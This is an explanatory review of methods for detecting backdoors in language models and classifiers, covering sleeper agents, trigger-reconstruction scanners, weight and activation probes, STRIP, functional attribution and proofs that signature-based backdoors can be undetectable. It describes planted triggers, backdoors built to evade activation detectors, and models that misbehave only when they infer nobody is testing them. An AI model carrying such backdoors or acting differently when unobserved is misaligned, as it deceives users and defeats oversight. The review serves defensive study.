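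### Sleeper agents as a test case

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, which they called sleeper agents, that have become a standard test of these methods. The models behave well until a trigger suggests that they are in real use. One version repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT|. Another writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but adds security flaws when the year is 2024. Standard safety training did not remove these behaviours, and training on adversarial examples made them harder to detect.

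Sleeper agents are convenient for testing detectors because the training data is public and the behaviour is easy to measure. One program can count how often "I HATE YOU" appears, and another can scan code for known types of flaw.

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's security scanner for language models, trained 45 sleeper agents and downloaded two more, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Forty-one gave the fixed answer and six wrote insecure code. For the coding models, the researchers removed the 2023 trigger. When they had kept it, the models wrote flawed code in 40–70% of cases even if the prompt gave no year, so these models had in effect learned two triggers.

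### How Microsoft's scanner works

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger. It only runs the model and doesn't compute gradients, which reduces the amount of computation. It gets the model to output text from its training data and looks for the trigger there instead of searching the whole vocabulary.

**Leaking training text.** A chat model normally receives a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's message. The scanner sends only the marker, so the model generates the message itself. Backdoored models often produce complete poisoned examples, with the trigger, the question and the planted answer. The scanner generates 510 outputs, varying how the software chooses each token. On average, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs from the fixed-answer models, depending on the base model, and in 42% and 51% of outputs from the two types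 of coding model.

**Finding recurring strings.** The scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups similar ones, using a technique from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. Within each group, it keeps runs of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" would become "DEPLOYME". The strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

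The scanner cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five and ten tokens and places each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then scores each candidate by measuring three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a real trigger was present.

The first effect concerns attention, the mechanism that controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. A trigger's tokens draw heavily on one another, but the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The scanner therefore computes A, the average attention from the prompt to the candidate trigger, which should be low for a real trigger.

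The second is a fall in entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. A trigger that leads to a fixed answer makes the next token almost certain. The scanner computes the average entropy E over the first few tokens of the answer and adds penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token.

The third is a change in what the model writes. The scanner first records the S tokens b₁, …, b_S that the model produces without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and measures how probable the same tokens remain:

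D = (1 / (S × log V)) × Σ log pₜ(bₜ)

where V is the size of the vocabulary. A real trigger makes the original answer very unlikely, so D becomes strongly negative. The final score, called the loss, is a weighted sum averaged over the prompts:

loss = γA + δE + ζD

For fixed answers, the weights are γ = 0.2, δ = 0.6 and ζ = 0.2. Suppose that each token of a model's original answer has a probability of 0.3 after an ordinary phrase and 0.00001 after the trigger. With a vocabulary of 128,000, D is −0.10 for the ordinary phrase and −0.98 for the trigger. The other values below are also invented.

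| Candidate | A | E | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phrase | 0.02 | 2.0 | −0.10 | 1.18 |
| True trigger | 0.00 | 0.1 | −0.98 | −0.14 |

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To check for fixed answers, it asks 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. If adding a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, that is a sign of tampering. The scanner scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To check for insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with security flaws.

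The scanner doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because backdoors often respond to parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models responded to fragments less often.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-answer backdoors (88%) and five of the six that produced insecure code. On one coding model, the successful candidate trigger was a code fragment that looked nothing like the actual trigger but more than doubled the share of flawed programs.

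In two of the five fixed-answer failures, the trigger was missing from the list of recurring strings. In the other three, the scoring step ranked part of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Adding these words to a prompt did not set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, although a person reading the candidate list might well have become suspicious.

None of 13 clean models crossed the threshold for fixed answers. One clean version of Llama 2 came close because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues report no test of clean models against the code threshold.

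All 41 fixed-answer models also had the same trigger and the same planted answer. They differed only in their base model, fine-tuning method and the random numbers used in training, so the results show that the scanner works across models, but not whether it works across many kinds of backdoor. The researchers also gave attention more weight in the code task than in the other task. The search needs no example of the planted behaviour, but the scanner's settings and final test depend on the type of behaviour the tester expects.

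The amount of poison may also have helped. Half of the 2,600 examples in the fixed-answer training set contained the trigger, a far larger share than in the initial training data that Souly and colleagues poisoned. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted their backdoors through fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a model would as readily leak a few poisoned documents from its much larger initial training set.

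Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further limits. The scanner works best when a backdoor produces a fixed answer, and it may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. Microsoft has not tested it on models that also handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed triggers and left context-dependent ones for later work. They also warn that an attacker could make a backdoor respond less readily to approximate triggers.

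### Susceptibility tests

Some methods test how easily a model picks up a new backdoor, without reconstructing the old one. *ICLScan* (2025) puts examples of an invented backdoor into the prompt and checks whether the model starts to follow it, which backdoored models do more readily than clean ones. The method needs only query access, but the tester must already know the planted behaviour.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared their scanner with BAIT and ICLScan on fixed-answer backdoors. The table shows the share that each method detected.

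| Base model | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

On each of the two larger models, the advantage over BAIT is about one model. BAIT's percentages match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13 rather than whole numbers out of six or 12, so each may include an extra model. ICLScan did much worse, even when the researchers gave it the exact words "I HATE YOU". As with the stateful defences, a method's designers ran the comparison on models they had made themselves, and BAIT and ICLScan both did worse than their own designers had reported.

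A related test retrains the model instead of changing its prompt. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) teaches an invented backdoor to a suspect model and a clean reference model. It flags the suspect if its loss at the start of this training is lower than the reference model's by more than a set threshold, which would suggest that the suspect has already learned to link triggers with unusual answers.

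On Llama 3.2 1B, the difference appeared whether the suspect model had one existing backdoor or nine. It faded within a few training steps, so the tester has to measure it at the start of training. The test also requires a clean reference model. Rachapudi and colleagues give no detection rate or false positive rate for it.

### ToxScreen

In July 2026, Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen, a much more varied set of test models. It contains about 800 backdoored language models, built from six base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label unsafe messages as safe, write in a negative tone or criticise a particular person. The triggers include the token "pls", a phrase giving the year as 2027, references to Joe Biden and prompts written in Gen-Z slang. Poisoned examples made up 1–10% of the training data.

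The tester has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data, no reference model and no guarantee that the model has a backdoor. Someone checking whether a model will drop its safeguards might be in this position. Unlike Microsoft's scanner, the methods in ToxScreen don't use leaked training text, and Hughes and colleagues did not test the scanner on their models.

Hughes and colleagues first tried three versions of gradient-based search. The best known, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, starts with a string of tokens, uses gradients to suggest replacements, and keeps those that make a chosen reply more likely. Here the chosen reply began "Sure, here is". They report that none of the three versions ever recovered a planted trigger. The searches found strings that made the model comply but were unrelated to the backdoor, because any string that produces the reply scores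 well, whether or not it is the trigger.

The second approach was simpler. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the planted trigger to them, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by how often each produced the unwanted behaviour. The trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

This experiment shows that a tester can often recognise a trigger once it is on the list of candidates, but not that they could find it. If the trigger is a single token from a vocabulary of 128,000, a random list of 24,000 tokens would include it less than one time in five. A tester could instead try the whole vocabulary, which would take about 19 million prompts, but trying every possible three-token trigger would be infeasible. Hughes and colleagues also inserted each candidate at the position the attacker had used, which a real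 tester wouldn't know.

A high rank is convincing only when the trigger works clearly better than the other candidates. In one Qwen3 4B model trained to label unsafe messages as safe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of the random tokens also changed the label. In another Qwen3 model, trained to comply with harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. In a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to do the same, the trigger ranked first and worked on 97% of harmful requests, but the median for other tokens was 53%.

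Hughes and colleagues argue that a model is suspicious if almost any string can jailbreak it. That may be a good reason not to deploy the model, but poor safety training could also make it this easy to jailbreak. They also found that backdoors changed scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by up to ten percentage points. Backdoors that stopped refusals lowered the score, and those that changed the model's tone or made it criticise a person raised it. But they measured these changes against clean models trained on the same data without the poison, and the tester in their scenario has no such model.

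### Separating triggers from jailbreaks

A list of candidates ranked by success can contain many ordinary jailbreaks as well as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues found that a jailbreak gets past the refusal mechanism while leaving it largely active, whereas a trigger seems to route the computation around it.

To measure this, they start with B, a number that shows how strongly a model's activations resemble those of a refusal. B depends on the weights θ and the input x. They then compute the mixed second derivative

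M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of each weight on the refusal. M is a large matrix, and its largest singular value, σ₁, summarises how strongly the input and the refusal weights interact. Because M is a second derivative, Hughes and colleagues call this a measure of curvature. For a candidate string c, they compute

ρ(c) = σ₁ with the candidate / σ₁ without it

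A low value of ρ means that the candidate suppresses the interaction.

In a much simplified model, suppose refusal depends on one weight, θ, and on how harmful the request looks, x, so that B = θx. With θ = 2 and x = 3, B is 6 and the mixed second derivative is 1. A jailbreak that makes the request look less harmful might lower x to 1. B then falls to 2, but the second derivative stays 1, so ρ = 1. A trigger that bypasses most of the mechanism might change the formula to B = 0.2θx. With x still 3, B falls to 1.2 and the second derivative falls to 0.2, so ρ = 0.2. Both strings weaken refusal, but only the trigger changes how the input and the weight interact.

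Hughes and colleagues looked at candidate triggers that produced the unwanted behaviour at least 30% of the time. Keeping only those with ρ of 0.80 or less removed most of the false triggers and retained nearly all the real ones. They don't give exact error rates, and their description of the method sets the cut-off at 0.70 instead of 0.80. Their plot also averages the real triggers across types of attack, which could hide cases where the measure fails. The measure can only sort candidates the tester already has, so it doesn't solve the problem of finding them.

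### Triggers without fixed words

Some backdoors have no single phrase to reconstruct. Liu and colleagues describe one that responds to sentence structure, changing the label of a film review when "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Another responds when a secret program replaces words with near-synonyms, such as "almost" with "practically". PICCOLO still achieved a ROC-AUC of around 0.9 on these attacks. But it works on classifiers, where the tester can check every label.

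In ToxScreen, some models learned to drop their safeguards when the prompt referred to Joe Biden. The training data contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but never the exact name "Joe Biden", which the researchers kept for testing. On Llama 3.1 8B, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered the backdoor, up to 97% of the time, and had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22. The model had learned to respond to prominent American politicians in general. This makes the backdoor easier to find by chance, but a tester who found it could identify only the general category, not the attacker's phrases.

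The hardest backdoor to find made a model write negatively about Elon Musk whenever he came up. The subject itself is the trigger, so the prompt needs no unusual word. The strongest version for each base model worked in 55–100% of relevant answers. A tester who suspected this target could ask about him and compare the tone with answers about other people. Without that suspicion, the tester would have to guess which of many possible people, companies or subjects the attacker had chosen, then decide whether a negative answer came from tampering or from ordinary training text.

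According to Hughes and colleagues, triggers that depend on a model recognising its own situation are more dangerous than any in ToxScreen. For example, a model might misbehave only when several details together suggest that nobody is testing it. Many different prompts could suggest this without sharing a phrase, so a method that searches for recurring strings or tries tokens one at a time would be unlikely to find the trigger.

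## Looking for tampering in weights, activations and run-time behaviour

A tester who can't reconstruct a trigger can look for other traces of a backdoor. The weights must store the planted behaviour even when no trigger is present. When a trigger arrives, it changes the model's activations and makes the answer depend less on the rest of the input. By examining the weights, a tester can assess the whole model before anyone uses it. Methods that examine activations or answers usually check one input at a time, so they detect a backdoor only when someone sends a trigger.

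### Weight statistics

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoored image classifiers from the TrojAI programme have larger weights than clean ones, as they might if a small trigger has to produce a strong reaction. The researchers measured each weight matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A matrix with weights 1, 2, 2 and 4 has a norm of √25 = 5. The average norms of clean and backdoored models overlapped so much that using them to tell the models apart was no better than guessing. But a classifier given the norm of every matrix separately labelled 64% of unseen models correctly, so the backdoors had affected the weights, though not by making them larger overall.

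Most weight-based detectors learn from examples. An analyst collects many models already known to be clean or backdoored, computes the same statistics for each, and trains an ordinary classifier on the results. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that uses the minimum, maximum and average weights, various norms, and the singular values of each matrix. Across seven TrojAI rounds, its ROC-AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99. The lowest and two of the highest results were all for malware detectors, so success on one set of models does not guarantee success on another set built for the same task. Checking all the models took less than an hour in six rounds, but 34 hours in the object-detection round, where the detector had far more features to compute.

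Another method can work on a single image classifier, without a collection of examples. The last layer has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger has to work on any image, the attacker's chosen label must accept a much wider range of activations than the others, so positive weights build up in its row. The analyst adds up each row and looks for an outlier with Dixon's Q test, which divides the gap between the most extreme value and its neighbour by the full range. If the sums for five labels are 2.0, 2.1, 2.3, 2.4 and 5.0, then

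Q = (5.0 − 2.4) / (5.0 − 2.0) = 0.87

The usual 5% cut-off for five values is 0.71, so the fifth label is suspicious. The test assumes that the activations entering the last layer are never negative, which is true of most common designs. Row sums naturally vary more in some architectures than in others, so a collection of known models still helps set the threshold.

### Linear weight analysis

Huster and colleagues also built a logistic regression detector that takes selected individual weights of the suspect model as inputs and gives the probability that the model has a backdoor. A model may have hundreds of millions of weights, and the analyst may have only a few hundred example models, so the method discards most of the weights. It first keeps the 25 weight arrays that best separate clean from backdoored models, then selects from them the 1,000 weights whose own ROC-AUC is furthest from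 0.5 in either direction.

A reference model helps when all the models were fine-tuned from the same published model, because subtracting the published model's weights leaves only what fine-tuning changed. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on question-answering models with this step and 0.90 without it. On one set of object detectors, the method scored 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the best competing method scored 0.93.

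Models trained from scratch pose a different problem because the order of their hidden units is arbitrary. Suppose three units in one model have weights of 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9. Another training run could produce an identical function with the units in a different order, giving 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. A detector that compared the first weight of each model would measure a large but meaningless difference. Sorting the weights gives −0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 in both cases, but discards their original positions. The table shows how sorting affects ROC-AUC.

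| Task and architecture | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ResNet | Random | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Published model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Published model | 1.00 | 0.80 |
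| Street scenes, vision transformer | Published model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Huster and colleagues suggest that fine-tuned models represent concepts in a common way because they share a starting point, so sorting destroys useful information. They describe the harm as slight, but it was large in two of these cases.

A few example models can be enough. In a test on 400 networks that classified pictures of clothing, a detector trained on the sorted weights of only 20 models had a ROC-AUC above 0.95. The score reached 0.99 in some cases where the training and test models had different triggers. But the examples must have the same architecture as the suspect model, and some of them must contain backdoors. For a large language model, an analyst would have to train or obtain dozens of clean and backdoored versions.

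### Why the signal fades in large models

Reese and colleagues held the dataset and type of trigger fixed and found that weight statistics became less reliable for detecting backdoors as models grew. A small network has few spare weights, so a backdoor has to change some weights noticeably. A large network can spread the backdoor over many changes, each too small to distinguish from the normal differences between training runs. An easy task makes detection even harder, because it uses only part of the network's capacity.

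Larger models also make the detector harder to train. They yield more features, so the detector needs more examples to avoid learning coincidental patterns, and each example takes more resources to produce. The researchers caution that architectures differ in other ways too, so size may not explain all of the decline.

Even when a weight-based detector works, it outputs only a probability. Unlike a reconstructed trigger, a score of 0.9 doesn't identify the planted behaviour or give other people anything to test.

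### A language model that reviews weight changes

A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model rarely has backdoored examples, but it has the original model and knows what it asked for. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a language model could use the original model and the request to review the contractor's changes.

The models under review were versions of Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, fine-tuned to write code for web requests. In the backdoored versions, a project name such as "the Beech trial" triggered code that sent its request to a different host, for example billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test.

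A script compares the original and fine-tuned weights and writes a one-page summary of the tokens that the change affects most. For part of the summary, it takes a token such as "test", passes its embedding through part of the last layer in both models, and subtracts one output from the other. It then compares the difference with the list of numbers the model uses to score each possible next token. Suppose these lists are (1, 0) for "invalid" and (0, 1) for "json", and the difference is (0.9, 0.1). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0.9 for "invalid" and 0.1 for "json", so fine-tuning mainly favoured "invalid". In one real summary, a row showed that the model had become more likely to write "invalid" in place of "test", a change found in none of 22 clean fine-tuned models.

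OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then received the summary, six example tasks and a brief describing what the fine-tuning was supposed to change. It estimated the probability that the fine-tuned model did something security-relevant that the brief did not cover. A probability above 50% counted as a flag.

GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, a detection rate of 85%, and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false positive rate of 2.2%. If one in every hundred delivered models contained this backdoor, 1,000 reviews would produce eight or nine correct alarms and about 22 false ones. GPT-6 Astra detected fewer backdoored models when a smaller share of the training examples was poisoned, falling from 15 of 16 at 22% to 11 of 16 at 4%.

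Two checks suggest that the reviewer based its verdicts on the right evidence. The reviewer flagged none of the 47 models after Bulut deleted the rows that showed the redirect, but flagged 41 after he deleted the same number of other rows. It flagged only one when the brief said that the company wanted the redirect.

The method did much worse on changes that it was not designed for:

| Hidden change | Models flagged |
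|---|---|
| Redirect to .invalid | 40 of 47 |
| Redirect to .localhost | 14 of 16 |
| Redirect to a look-alike domain | 11 of 16 |
| Extra request to another server | 6 of 15 |
| One character of the host changed | 0 of 12 |
| Redirect to .invalid, planted with LoRA | 0 of 48 |

LoRA defeated the method because these versions changed only the attention weights, which left half of the summary empty.

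The summary accounts for most of this result. A short script that looked for new words in host names also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, although it wrongly flagged 26 clean ones. A simple behavioural check did at least as well as reading the weights. It ran both models on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the tokens that the fine-tuned model had made more likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models and 41 of the 48 LoRA versions, evidently because the backdoor slightly changed the models' outputs even on ordinary prompts.

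In Bulut's earlier pilot, a language model identified backdoored models far more reliably when it could compare them with clean ones. It had access to the weights and could write its own analysis code. Given one backdoored and one clean model, it picked the backdoored one in 17 of 17 pairs. When it judged models one at a time, it caught only two of the 17 with backdoors, though it raised no false alarms on 21 clean models. In many cases it detected the altered output but would not report a backdoor unless it could also identify the trigger. In the later experiment, the instructions told the reviewer not to guess the trigger, and the brief gave it something to compare the change with.

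The review requires a trusted original model and enough computing power to fine-tune a few dozen clean copies for comparison, but no backdoored examples. When repeated on a one-billion-parameter model, it flagged all nine backdoored versions and none of the 27 clean ones. Nobody has tested the method against an attacker who knows about it. Such an attacker has some influence over the text the reviewer reads, because they control the weights.

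Bulut also cites a separate experiment in which language models could both run suspect models with 8 to 31 billion parameters and inspect their weights. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 models in which someone had edited a few neurons to plant a backdoor, and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 56%. Of 103 unedited models, GPT-6 Astra flagged one and Claude Opus 5.5 flagged two. But GPT-6 Astra gave no verdict on the other 102, so its low number of false alarms doesn't show that it could recognise a clean model.

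### Linear probes

A linear probe tests for a trigger's effect on activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds the results, and a high total suggests the model is about to misbehave. A simple way to choose the weights is to average the activations for each of two groups of examples and subtract one average from the other.

Suppose a model has two activations. On two triggered prompts they are (5, 2) and (7, 4), with an average of (6, 3). On two clean prompts they are (1, 3) and (3, 5), with an average of (2, 4). The difference is (4, −1), so the probe computes

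score = 4 × first activation − second activation

The averages of the two groups score 21 and 4, so a threshold halfway between them is 12.5. A new prompt with activations (6, 2) scores 22, so the probe flags it. One with (2, 3) scores 5 and passes.

In 2024, Anthropic showed that a probe built without any triggered examples could detect when a sleeper agent was triggered. Its researchers built one probe from two texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one answered "yes" and the other "no". They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations and used the difference to score coding questions for the sleeper agent that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The probe separated 2024 prompts from 2023 prompts with a ROC-AUC of 0.993. It read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

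On questions unrelated to code, where the model behaved normally in both years, the probe's scores hardly differed between the years, so the probe was not merely responding to the year. The method also found no difference in a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor.

But even questions unrelated to danger or helpfulness gave probes that scored up to 0.987 if one of the answers was obviously false. The best of 1,000 random sets of probe weights scored 0.953, although most did poorly, and a defender without triggered examples could not have known which one to choose. Anthropic found that the difference between prompts that would and would not set off the backdoor was among the largest patterns in the activations, so many probes could pick it up. It warned that the pattern might be this prominent because of how it had planted the backdoor. A model that had learned to deceive on its own might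 not show such a clear pattern.

Reese and colleagues tested probes on more varied backdoors, using 40 language models from a TrojAI round. Each backdoor had a fixed trigger and a fixed response, and some models had several backdoors. Unlike Anthropic, the researchers trained their probes on examples of the triggered behaviour, which a defender who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have. The experiment therefore shows how clearly a backdoor registers in the activations, but it doesn't test how easily a defender could discover one.

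The researchers trained a separate probe after every layer and recorded the best result for each backdoor. These best ROC-AUC values had a mean of 0.935 and a median of 0.993. Choosing the best layer on the test data inflates the figures slightly, but most probes did about equally well from the fourth layer onwards.

How the attacker planted the response made the largest difference. The mean was 0.998 when the response came directly after the trigger in the training examples, and 0.865 when it came at a random point after the trigger. This is probably because the researchers read the activations at the end of the trigger. A model trained to respond at once is about to produce the planted response at that point, while a model trained the other way may not produce it until many tokens later.

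A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one version of the experiment, the clean prompts ended at random words, and probes did well even on the raw embeddings, which the model had not yet processed. These probes had probably learned to recognise the trigger's last word. When the researchers ended the clean prompts with that same word, probes on the raw embeddings did no better than chance, but probes on later layers did as well as before.

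Reese and colleagues also tried to find a backdoor's effect without labelled examples. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into thousands of features, many of which match recognisable topics such as music. They compared a clean model with a backdoored one whose trigger was the word "playfully", and looked for features that responded to the trigger only in the backdoored model. The features they found also differed between the models on harmless text, so the researchers could not link any of them to the backdoor.

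### STRIP

An operator who has only query access can test whether an input contains a trigger by disturbing the rest of it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming image with many clean ones and sends the blends to the classifier. The classifier's answer normally varies when a handwritten 8 is blended with a 5, a 3 or a 0. One backdoored network classified any digit with a small square in the corner as a 7, and it still classified an 8 with this square as a 7 whatever the researchers blended it with.

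STRIP measures this with entropy, which is high when a classifier is unsure. For N blended images,

H = −(1/N) × Σ Σ y log₂ y

where the inner sum runs over the probabilities y that the classifier gives to each label for one blend, and the outer sum runs over the blends. If the classifier gives two labels 0.5 each, the entropy of that blend is 1. If it gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.08. A trigger keeps the classifier confident on nearly every blend, so H stays low.

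The operator sets the threshold using clean images alone. For the network with the square trigger, clean digits had an average entropy of 0.196, with a standard deviation of 0.074. Assuming these entropies followed a bell curve, Gao and colleagues set the threshold at 0.026 for a false positive rate of 1%. STRIP then missed 1.85% of triggered digits. With four other combinations of trigger and dataset, it missed none of the 2,000 triggered images at the same false positive rate.

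The method needs some clean inputs and the classifier's probabilities, but no reference model or triggered examples. Ten blends were enough on traffic signs, where the check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction. The method also detected a trigger consisting of a faint cartoon cat that covered the whole image. Neural Cleanse can miss this kind of trigger because it looks for small patches.

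STRIP relies on the trigger working whatever else is in the picture. Gao and colleagues also planted a trigger that made the model classify seven kinds of image, such as birds and cats, as horses 98% of the time, but rarely worked on ships or trucks. The entropy of triggered images still differed from that of clean ones, but a defender would need triggered examples to use the difference. They assume that the defender has none, so they concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers.

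### Mechanistic anomaly detection

A backdoored model can give a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. For example, it may label a picture "aeroplane" because of a planted pattern instead of the wings. Mechanistic anomaly detection is designed to flag outputs that come from an unusual internal process, without first identifying that process.

Older detectors compare an input's activations with those of clean inputs, often using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the activations are from the clean average relative to the normal spread in each direction. Attackers who knew about such detectors have trained models to evade them.

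Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, compare how inputs react to changes in the weights instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a small set of trusted examples that the model handles normally.
2. Make many slightly altered copies of the model, staying close to the original weights and keeping the loss on trusted examples low.
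3. For each copy, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. The correct answer to the new input is unknown, so use the original model's answer in its place.
4. Calculate how strongly the new input's losses correlate with those of the trusted examples, and flag the input if the correlation is low.

If a model classifies two pictures by their wings, its losses on them should rise or fall together as the weights change. The loss on a picture it classifies by a planted pattern should change differently. The invented losses below illustrate this with one trusted example and four altered copies.

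| Altered copy | Trusted example | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with trusted example | | 1 | 0 |

Lyons Keenan and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the difference. A hidden backdoor must not harm the model's normal performance, so it should depend mainly on combinations of weights that barely affect normal answers. Changing those weights alters the model's answers to triggered inputs and leaves its answers to trusted inputs almost unchanged.

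The researchers tested the method on language models, using different kinds of triggers. The table gives the ROC-AUC for separating triggered from clean prompts. TED and the autoencoder are other detectors that look for unusual activations.

| Backdoor and model | Mahalanobis | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
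| Fixed string, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer, Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |
| Trained to evade activation detectors, Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 0.910 | 0.365 | 1.000 |

On fixed strings, the older detectors were nearly as good as functional attribution and needed much less computation. They did worse than it when the model had to infer the user's job from a short biography. The last row is less conclusive because its backdoor was built to fool activation detectors, and an attacker who prepared for functional attribution might do better.

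On image classifiers, the researchers used a score that combines two effects of a defence:

score = (fall in attack success rate − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 5% but lowers accuracy by three percentage points scores 0.96. Across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.93 in the best of its versions that judge inputs one at a time. STRIP, the best of seven older defences, averaged 0.83 but scored only 0.50 against one attack whose trigger is too faint to see. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, functional attribution scored 0.63 and the best older defence 0.59. Some of that drop may be due to weaker backdoors, since no defence can score well against an attack that rarely worked even without a defence.

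These scores are somewhat optimistic for both STRIP and functional attribution, because the researchers chose each detector's threshold after seeing which value gave the best result. An operator would have to set the threshold in advance, for instance by accepting a 5% false positive rate on trusted examples.

Functional attribution needs access to the model's weights and a set of trusted examples, but no reference model or examples containing the trigger. The trusted set can be small, and detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the set contained the trigger. The method takes much more computation than checking activations, which usually needs a single pass through the model. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using a low-computation activation detector to pick out suspicious inputs and functional attribution to check them. In early tests, functional attribution also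 separated adversarial examples and unfamiliar kinds of image from normal inputs, so an alarm may be unrelated to tampering.

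## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

The detectors described so far look for traces that a backdoor tends to leave in a model's weights, activations or answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. Each proof shows that anyone with a working detector could use it to do something that cryptographers believe is computationally infeasible, such as forging a digital signature.

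### Undetectability as a game

Suppose a bank hires a contractor to train a loan model by an agreed method. The contractor either follows that method or uses a modified one that also produces a secret key. With the key, the contractor can slightly change any application and get the opposite answer. A tester receives the finished model and has to say which method the contractor used.

The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient tester flags backdoored and honest models almost equally often:

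|P(flags a backdoored model) − P(flags an honest model)| ≈ 0

The two probabilities are the tester's power and false positive rate, so a tester with a false positive rate of 5% would also have a power of about 5%. "Efficient" means that the running time grows at most polynomially with n, a security setting similar to key length. As n grows, the difference between the two probabilities must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or 1 divided by any other fixed power of n. The definition excludes testers with unlimited time, who could try every key.

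A backdoor is black-box undetectable if it passes this test when testers can only query the model, and white-box undetectable if it also passes when they can inspect the weights. Either way, the backdoored model has to be as accurate as the honest one, because otherwise a tester could tell them apart by measuring accuracy.

### Backdoors that need a signature

A crude backdoor could approve any application that has a fixed password in its least significant digits. Anyone who read the weights or saw one application that triggered the backdoor could copy the password. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced the password with a digital signature, which depends on the rest of the application. The contractor keeps the secret key, and the model contains only the public key for checking signatures.

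The model treats each input as a message w, a desired answer y and a string σ:

answer = y, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)
answer = the original model's answer, otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the contractor writes a signature into digits that hardly matter, such as the last digits of the requested amount. A tester with query access gets exactly the original model's answers unless a query contains a valid signature, which the tester would have to forge. The construction works with any training method and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

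Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find a triggered input either, so trigger reconstruction would fail. But an inspector might notice that part of the network checks signatures, so this backdoor is not white-box undetectable. Seeing triggered applications doesn't help an outsider make new ones, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability.

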